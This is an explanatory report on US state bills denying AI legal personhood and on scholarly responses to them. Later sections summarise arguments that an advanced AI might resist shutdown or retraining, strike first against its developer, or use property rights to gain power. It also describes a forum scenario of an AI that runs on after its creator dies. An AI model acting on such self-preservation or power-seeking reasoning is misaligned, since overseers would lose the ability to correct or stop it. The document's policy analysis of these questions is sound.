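Claggett chairs the House Technology and Innovation Committee, which has had the bill since 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* page lists hearings on October 21, November 4 and November 13 of that year, and none since. Five witnesses besides Claggett testified. Two supported the bill, David Edmonson of TechNet opposed it, and Scott and Stephanie Stock of Ohio Advocates for Medical Freedom appeared as interested parties.

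The second supporter was John Crisp, founder of the Toledo company FalconForge AI. The Blade's *Lawmakers seek to ban AI models that encourage physical harm* (2025) quoted him as saying that "the rule of law applies to people, not programs." Crisp wanted mandatory audit trails showing which human made which decision, when, and from what data. His company says its own systems must keep their reasoning legible to humans, so it would presumably find such rules easy to follow. The suggestion is still useful, because a rule that the human is always responsible doesn't help much if nobody can identify that human.

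Scott also asked the committee to replace "sentience" with "consciousness," because animals are sentient and nobody considers them rational decision makers. The bill already denies AI systems both sentience and consciousness. Claggett said after the third hearing that amendments were coming, especially to the definition of AI. In April 2026 the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page still listed the introduced version as current.

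The bill now looks very unlikely to pass. Ford (2026), in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*, reported in November that eight AI bills were pending in Claggett's committee. Any bill not passed by the time the two-year session ends in December lapses, and Claggett or someone else would have to reintroduce it.

Ohio's other AI bills had also stalled. Asked why in the spring, House Speaker Matt Huffman said that lawmakers found the technology hard to understand, according to WCPO's *Why Ohio doesn't have any artificial intelligence regulations*. He also raised the federal government's power over interstate commerce. In December 2025 President Trump had signed an executive order that threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Claggett had already joined 280 state lawmakers in a letter opposing an attempt in Congress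 to block state AI laws, as State Affairs' *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws* (2025) reported. He predicted then that his committee would advance many of its bills.

### Missouri's earlier version

Most of the Ohio bill's text had already appeared in Missouri. Representative Amato sponsored House Bill 1462 in Missouri's 2025 session, which ended in May, four months before Claggett introduced his bill. The official summary, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1462 -- AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, matches the Ohio bill almost section by section. Both deny that AI systems have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings." Both void AI marriages and appointments to corporate office, and both list types of property in the same order, from real estate to digital assets. Both also give the same three labels that do not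 excuse a developer, including "value locked," a phrase that two drafters are very unlikely to have chosen independently.

Either Ohio's drafter worked from Missouri's bill or both worked from a circulated model bill. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), prepared for the legislature, noted that the Ohio bill defines "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviors that nobody specifically programmed, but never uses the term. The unused definition also suggests copying or hasty cutting.

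Ohio's drafter changed Missouri's rule on parent companies. Under Missouri's version, a court "may pierce the corporate veil" when an AI system has caused significant harm and one of the three grounds applies. Ohio's version keeps the same grounds, but parent companies are not liable for violations unless the injured person proves one of them. Ohio's wording is more favorable to parent companies, though the practical difference may be small.

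House Bill 1462 did not become law. Senator Mike Moon, a Republican, brought its main provisions back as Senate Bill 859, which a Senate committee heard in March 2026. Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, reported that it kept the non-sentience clause, the forbidden roles and the rule that an AI system cannot bear fault. Moon told the committee that the bill would not conflict with Trump's executive order. Jared Hankinson of the Missouri Chamber of Commerce was less sure and warned that a lawsuit over it could be costly. He also said that the bill's language was unclear and that such laws deter investment. Idaho's sponsors faced no such business opposition, probably because their law required nothing of companies. Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959 would likewise keep AI systems out of corporate office.

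### Oklahoma, Tennessee and Kentucky

In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard, a Republican, filed three separate AI bills for 2026. House Bill 3546 contained the personhood ban, while the other two dealt with state agencies' use of AI and with chatbots that might harm children. Maynard said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would," and mentioned people trying to marry AI companions and asking whether the systems were sentient. Like Claggett, he also wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto AI.

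The hammer is a good comparison for liability. Someone injured when a hammer's head flies off may have a claim against the manufacturer, and a neighbor hit with a hammer can sue the person who swung it. Neither claim requires a statute declaring that hammers are not persons. Maynard answered that the state should "get out in front" before anyone argues otherwise, which is close to the "proactive" reason Tammy Nichols gave in Idaho.

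The Oklahoma House passed the bill, and a Senate committee had recommended it by April 20, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). It did not advance further, and Maynard said in HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* that all three of his bills "got caught up in the Senate," along with many others. He may bring back some of the ideas, but Oklahoma representatives can run only eight bills a year.

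Tennessee's legislature passed Senate Bill 837, according to the same April update from Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm that tracks state AI bills. The firm describes personhood bills in general as barring AI from having legal status or counting as a person under state law.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 720 (2022) | Bars personhood for AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects; protects companies and cities | In force since July 1, 2022 |
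| Missouri HB 1462 (2025) | Declares AI non-sentient; bars personhood, marriage, corporate office and property; puts liability on people and companies | Did not pass |
| Ohio HB 469 (2025) | Nearly the same as Missouri HB 1462 | In House committee, with no hearing since November 2025 |
| Missouri SB 859 (2026) | Main provisions of HB 1462 | Senate committee hearing in March 2026 |
| Oklahoma HB 3546 (2026) | Bars AI from being a person or holding legal rights | Passed the House; stalled in the Senate |
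| Tennessee SB 837 | Bars AI from being a person under state law | Passed the legislature in April 2026 |

Kentucky's proposal, from September 2026, is unusual in having a Democratic sponsor, Representative Adrielle Camuel. Claggett, Moon and Maynard are Republicans, and nearly all Democrats in Idaho and Utah had voted against the earlier bans. One proposal doesn't establish a trend, but Democrats may find a bill about AI alone easier to support because it doesn't also deny personhood to animals and bodies of water.

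### How Idaho was cited

There is good evidence that reporters listed Idaho's law alongside the bills of 2025 and 2026, but not that the bills' sponsors used it as a precedent or borrowed its wording.

Neither Claggett, Moon and Maynard nor the Ohio witnesses mentioned Idaho in the remarks quoted by Evans, Didonna, SAN and HPPR or in the testimony that reached the press. They may still have known about Idaho's law, because reporters quote only a little of what people say at a hearing, and sponsors can know about another state's law without mentioning it. Claggett's religious argument resembles what Nichols told Kalantry in 2025 about human dignity and the Creator. But Nichols said this three years after Idaho passed its law, so it can't show that Ohio took its reasons from Idaho's debate.

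The wording of Ohio's bill suggests that it was not modeled on Idaho's law. Unlike North Dakota's 2023 bill, it has no savings clause and does not mention "environmental elements." The words it shares with Idaho's law, such as "granted" and "personhood," would appear in almost any ban on AI personhood. It most closely resembles Missouri's bill, and most of what the two share, including the marriage ban and the rules on parent companies, is absent from Idaho's two-sentence law.

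Press reports mention Idaho more often, but sometimes describe its law incorrectly. In an article on Ohio's bill, Fox News reported that Idaho's House Bill 720 "includes language that reserves legal rights and personhood for human beings." The Idaho bill has no such language, and its savings clause protects nonhuman entities, including companies and cities. The error may have started with the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which had described the bill in much the same way.

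SAN reported that Idaho and Utah had both stopped "any government entity" from recognizing AI as a legal person, attributing Utah's wording to Idaho. *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing future*, written by two scholars of citizenship for States Newsroom, also uses Utah's law as its comparison for Ohio's bill.

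## How AI-rights and model-welfare advocates responded

People who work on AI rights paid little attention to Idaho's law at first. The earliest published responses seem to date from 2024, when Linda Halsey called for repeal of the part on AI. Jaynes (2024), in *Personhood for artificial intelligence?*, presented Idaho and Utah as "a cautionary tale." Most other responses came after Ohio's bill made the news in late 2025. Some of the writers work on model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally and what would follow if they did. Others want a legal status for AI mainly because they think it would make people safer.

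### Twelve states and 29 interviews

In May 2026 Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander published *Denying Personhood to AI*, which they describe as the first comprehensive documentation of the state measures. They found bills in twelve states and enacted laws in four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. They use the term "exclusion bills" for both personhood bans and non-sentience clauses. Many of the bills share nearly identical text, and the researchers documented coordination across state lines. They found almost no organized opposition and little input from experts on AI or consciousness.

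The study traces the whole series back to Idaho. Idaho's law did come first, but most of the text the bills share is not Idaho's. Apart from North Dakota's first draft, the copying involves Utah's list of eleven categories and the provisions that appeared in Missouri's 2025 bill. The study's finding about opposition also needs qualifying. Defenders of the Great Salt Lake opposed Utah's bill, an animal-rights group later sued over it, and business groups objected to the Ohio and Missouri bills, but the bills mostly lacked organized opposition on behalf of AI systems.

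Smith and colleagues also interviewed 29 experts between February and April 2026, mostly for about an hour each, about how society should handle "digital minds," meaning AI systems that might be conscious. Nine were philosophers, five were legal scholars, four studied consciousness or cognition, and two worked on model welfare and ethics at AI labs. The other nine worked in policy, nonprofits or field-building. All 27 who discussed the state bills raised concerns. Some feared that a ban on legal personhood would be premature and would block trade that could benefit both people and AI systems. Others thought governments should not legislate on a scientific question. Many also said the bills would probably not matter much.

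That unanimity is weaker evidence than it sounds. The interviewers chose people whose work suggested they would have useful views, and a disproportionate number came from AI safety research in the US and UK. The interviewers say the sample is not representative, and they did not ask everyone the same questions. They also presented the bills as a group, although some only ban personhood and others also deny that AI is conscious. The result therefore doesn't show how many of the 27 would object to a law like Idaho's, which only bans personhood.

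The interviewees generally agreed that current AI systems should not have rights, and almost all opposed any legislation on digital minds for now. A few had mixed views, and one supported legislation of some kind. They were concerned about the scientific uncertainty, losing credibility by raising false alarms, and locking in rules that would be hard to change. They preferred quiet institution-building to public campaigns, which they thought people could mistake for industry hype. This preference probably helps explain why so few of them have fought the bills in public.

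Alexander and Caviola later wrote the AI Frontiers article, which discusses Idaho's House Bill 720 by name, and Alexander co-wrote two other pieces in this debate with the philosopher Jonathan Simon. The published criticism therefore comes from fewer people than the number of titles suggests.

### Consciousness by statute

Ohio's bill would declare AI systems nonsentient regardless of what anyone later discovers about them. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, object that whether something has feelings is a question of fact, which a legislature cannot settle by voting. Alexander, who is a human rights lawyer, and Simon both think it unlikely that current systems are conscious, and they agree that nobody should be able to marry one. But the law already stops people from marrying animals without declaring that animals feel nothing, and they see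 no reason to treat AI differently.

They contrast the bill with the Uniform Determination of Death Act, the model law on brain death, which they describe as a set of scientific indicators that experts frequently update. More precisely, the act is a short 1981 text that leaves the tests to "accepted medical standards." This supports their point even better, because the statute fixes the legal question but lets doctors improve the answer without going back to the legislature, whereas Ohio's bill would fix the answer too.

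Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, accepts that legislatures often codify science successfully, as with death and intoxication, but only where scientists broadly agree, which they do not on AI. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. By that estimate, Ohio's clause is more likely to be true than false in ten years, but Rost argues that the chance of error is far too high for a permanent declaration.

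The Ohio bill's clause declaring AI nonsentient is hard to defend as a legal fiction, because the bill also forbids anyone to consider an AI system conscious, and its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, defends it by predicting that AI will never be sentient. A defender could argue that the clause makes no scientific claim and treats AI as nonsentient only for legal purposes, just as courts treat a company as a person although nobody thinks it is human. That would be a good answer to the charge that legislators are doing metaphysics if the bill were limited to legal purposes.

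Idaho's text doesn't mention consciousness, so the objection doesn't apply to it. The statute also denies personhood to dogs, which can suffer, so proof that an AI system could suffer would not by itself contradict the statute. Rost blurs this difference by describing the laws and bills of at least nine states, including Idaho's, as declarations that AI cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status.

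Alexander and Simon also complain that Ohio's bill defines AI too broadly, but their example is less convincing. They ask whether a veteran with an AI-driven prosthetic limb, or a patient with a memory implant, would lose the right to marry. Both would almost certainly keep it, because the bill counts every natural person as a person, and someone with a prosthesis or implant is still a natural person. Alexander and Simon concede that the drafters can't have meant such a result. Their op-ed does not mention Idaho's law.

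### Getting rid of a ban

Rost's complaint that the laws have no built-in way to expire or be reconsidered does apply to Idaho. None of the laws or bills Rost lists has a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. They also don't provide for a review if the science changes or distinguish current AI systems from future ones. Rost proposes a ten-year sunset clause. With one, Idaho's ban would lapse on July 1, 2032, unless legislators voted to keep it.

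At a minimum, Rost wants the legislature to be required to review its ban if a body such as the National Academies, which advises the US government on science, finds that the understanding of AI cognition has materially changed. The model is the United Kingdom's standing committee on animal sentience, which advises Parliament as the evidence develops. Alexander and Simon had also asked Ohio for periodic review but did not say how often.

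AI Frontiers warns that laws can be difficult to undo, but the difficulty here is political. House Bill 720 went from proposal to law in one month, and Idaho could repeal it with another ordinary bill. Someone would have to put time and reputation into a bill to let software have rights, though, and few voters would thank them for it. A sunset clause would instead require supporters of the ban to act to keep it.

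Even so, legislators might renew the ban without much thought. Congress has renewed expiring powers more than once under both of Rost's precedents, the PATRIOT Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The trigger is probably better, because it would reopen the question when there was something new to discuss. Supporters would give up very little by accepting either. As Rost points out, Oklahoma could have added a sunset to its bill and still banned AI personhood today.

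Rost also fears that personhood bans will discourage research, and compares them to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, in which Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. The amendment did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell 96 percent. The analogy is poor, as Rost partly admits, because the personhood bans do not restrict anyone's budget. Four years after Idaho's ban, the AI company Anthropic was still publishing research on emotion-like structures inside its model, and Rost cites that research in the same article.

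How much any of this matters depends on whether early laws shape later ones. Smith and colleagues found this question unresolved among the people they interviewed. Policies made now might become hard to change, or larger historical forces might outweigh them. If those forces do outweigh them, Idaho's two-sentence statute will have little effect on how the law treats AI in 2050, with or without a sunset clause.

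### Giving AI something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes a case for AI rights that doesn't depend on consciousness. It proposes that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, because this would make them less likely to attack people. The proposal concerns future systems that are at least as capable as humans and pursue goals of their own. The argument is about the law in general, not about Idaho's or any other state's ban.

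Under current law such a system would be its developer's property. If its goals differed from the developer's, the developer would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would do better by striking first even though both would be better off at peace. Threatening to punish the system would not help much, since it already expects to be shut down. Promising not to shut it down would not help either, because people could break the promise whenever a better system came along.

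Repeated trade makes an attack less attractive. People might offer an AI system computing time to use as it likes in return for a cancer treatment, and then make further deals. In Salib and Goldstein's simplified model, a successful surprise attack gives the attacker a one-time gain of 10 points, while each round of honored contracts gives both sides 4. After three rounds, each side has gained 12 points, more than it would have gained by attacking.

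The numbers are illustrative, and peace is not guaranteed even in the model, because a side that expects an attack should still attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, to show that people intend to cooperate. By the same reasoning, a ban signals that people do not intend to cooperate, though Idaho's would be a weak signal because it had little to do with AI.

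The most serious reply is that property and contracts would give an AI system what it needs to gain power. It could buy computing hardware, weapons or political influence, and attack once it was sure to win. AI Frontiers raises the same danger and adds that AI systems are easy to copy, so a company could create enormous numbers of digital "persons," who could vote if the law let them. AI Frontiers suggests narrower bans, for example on AI voting or on access to bank accounts and the stock market.

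Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could make things worse in one situation, when an AI is strong enough to be dangerous but not yet strong enough to win a conflict easily. Such a system might use its rights to grow until it no longer needed peace. They would make an AI's rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own capabilities without human oversight, and they oppose giving AI any right to privacy, reproduction or self-improvement. They also argue that such a system would attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst rights would postpone the conflict.

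Salib and Goldstein's argument depends heavily on that last claim. In their model, a dangerous AI with no rights always does best by attacking. Someone who thinks developers can control such systems by technical means will see a real risk and little benefit in granting them rights. AI Frontiers is more cautious than Salib and Goldstein and says only that legal status might weaken or strengthen human control.

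Another objection is that rights would make it harder to shut an AI down. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) attribute this worry to four prominent figures, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari. Alexander and Simon reply first that the problem depends on the kind of personhood. A state can already dissolve a company, so an AI with the legal status of a company would have no right to exist that could block a shutdown. The problem would arise only if the law one day treated some AI systems as natural persons, with fundamental rights like a human being's.

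Even then, Alexander and Simon argue, American law would allow a switch that suspends the system and saves its state so that someone can restart it. Courts already accept quarantine and pretrial detention, which limit a person's liberty to protect others. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They think natural personhood might be the only status that secures an AI's cooperation when its survival is at stake, whereas Salib and Goldstein think rights against shutdown would do little for safety.

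A ban like Idaho's would stop judges from trying either version. It would be a small obstacle to Salib and Goldstein's plan, though, because they do not expect judges to create these rights. They want legislatures to change the law, and a legislature willing to let AI systems hold bank accounts could repeal section 5-346 in the same bill.

### Who answers for the harm

Supporters of the bans worry most about companies that blame their software. Siri Terjesen and Michael Ryall, who cite Idaho's and Utah's laws with approval, make this case most fully in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (2026). They argue that every corporation has directors, executives and shareholders whom a court can question and sometimes hold liable, while an AI person could own assets with no such human behind it. A developer might build chains of AI-owned shell companies, so that someone injured by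 a delivery robot would trace its ownership through three firms and find a program with no money.

They also argue that only beings that genuinely understand concepts such as fairness can be morally responsible, and that only moral responsibility can justify legal personhood. This is the weaker part of their case because companies already have legal personhood, which is as much a problem for this argument as for Claggett's religious one.

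The critics reply that existing law can already hold people and companies liable, and that a ban does nothing to improve it. AI Frontiers suggests strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm without proof that it was careless, as one way to deal with today's language models. It acknowledges that an agent acting on its own could be harder to deal with, because an injured person might find no human at fault, and gives this as one reason to keep some form of legal status available.

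Kalantry faults the reasoning behind Idaho's law but still opposes AI personhood. In *Legal Personhood of Potential People* she considers two safeguards, compulsory insurance for AI systems and lawsuits that go past the AI to hold its developer liable. She doubts the first because nobody knows how much harm AI might do, and therefore how much insurance is enough. She doubts the second because courts rarely let plaintiffs reach a company's owners. These are strong reasons not to grant AI personhood now, but weaker reasons to ban it permanently, since no American court or legislature has granted it.

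Supporters of these bans have a reason to act early. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) notes that law develops by analogy and that a lawyer could build a plausible case for AI personhood on the rights of corporations. A ban like Idaho's would block that argument before it reached a judge.

Idaho's law contains only a personhood ban, so a company there could still tell a jury that its software acted on its own. Kalantry describes a more direct rule in California, under which a defendant whose AI harmed someone cannot argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, combines a similar rule with a personhood ban. It would also make the most powerful AI models "products" under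 state liability law, treat their developers as the manufacturers, and void contracts that push a developer's liability onto smaller firms. Most of the bill's effect would come from provisions other than the personhood ban.

A ban can leave an injured person with nobody to sue. A critic of Ohio's bill describes, on an online forum, an AI system that keeps running on a scattered network of computers after its creator has died. It holds several million dollars in Bitcoin, harms someone, and would pay if a court ordered it to. The court could not give that order, because the bill voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable and the system cannot legally control the money.

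The authorities could still try to shut such a system down, so the critic goes too far in concluding that it would have no reason to stop. The case is also contrived, because it requires an AI that would pay if a court ordered it to but not otherwise. Still, the gap is real, and Idaho's law probably has it too, since an Idaho judge would have trouble ordering something that is not a person to pay.
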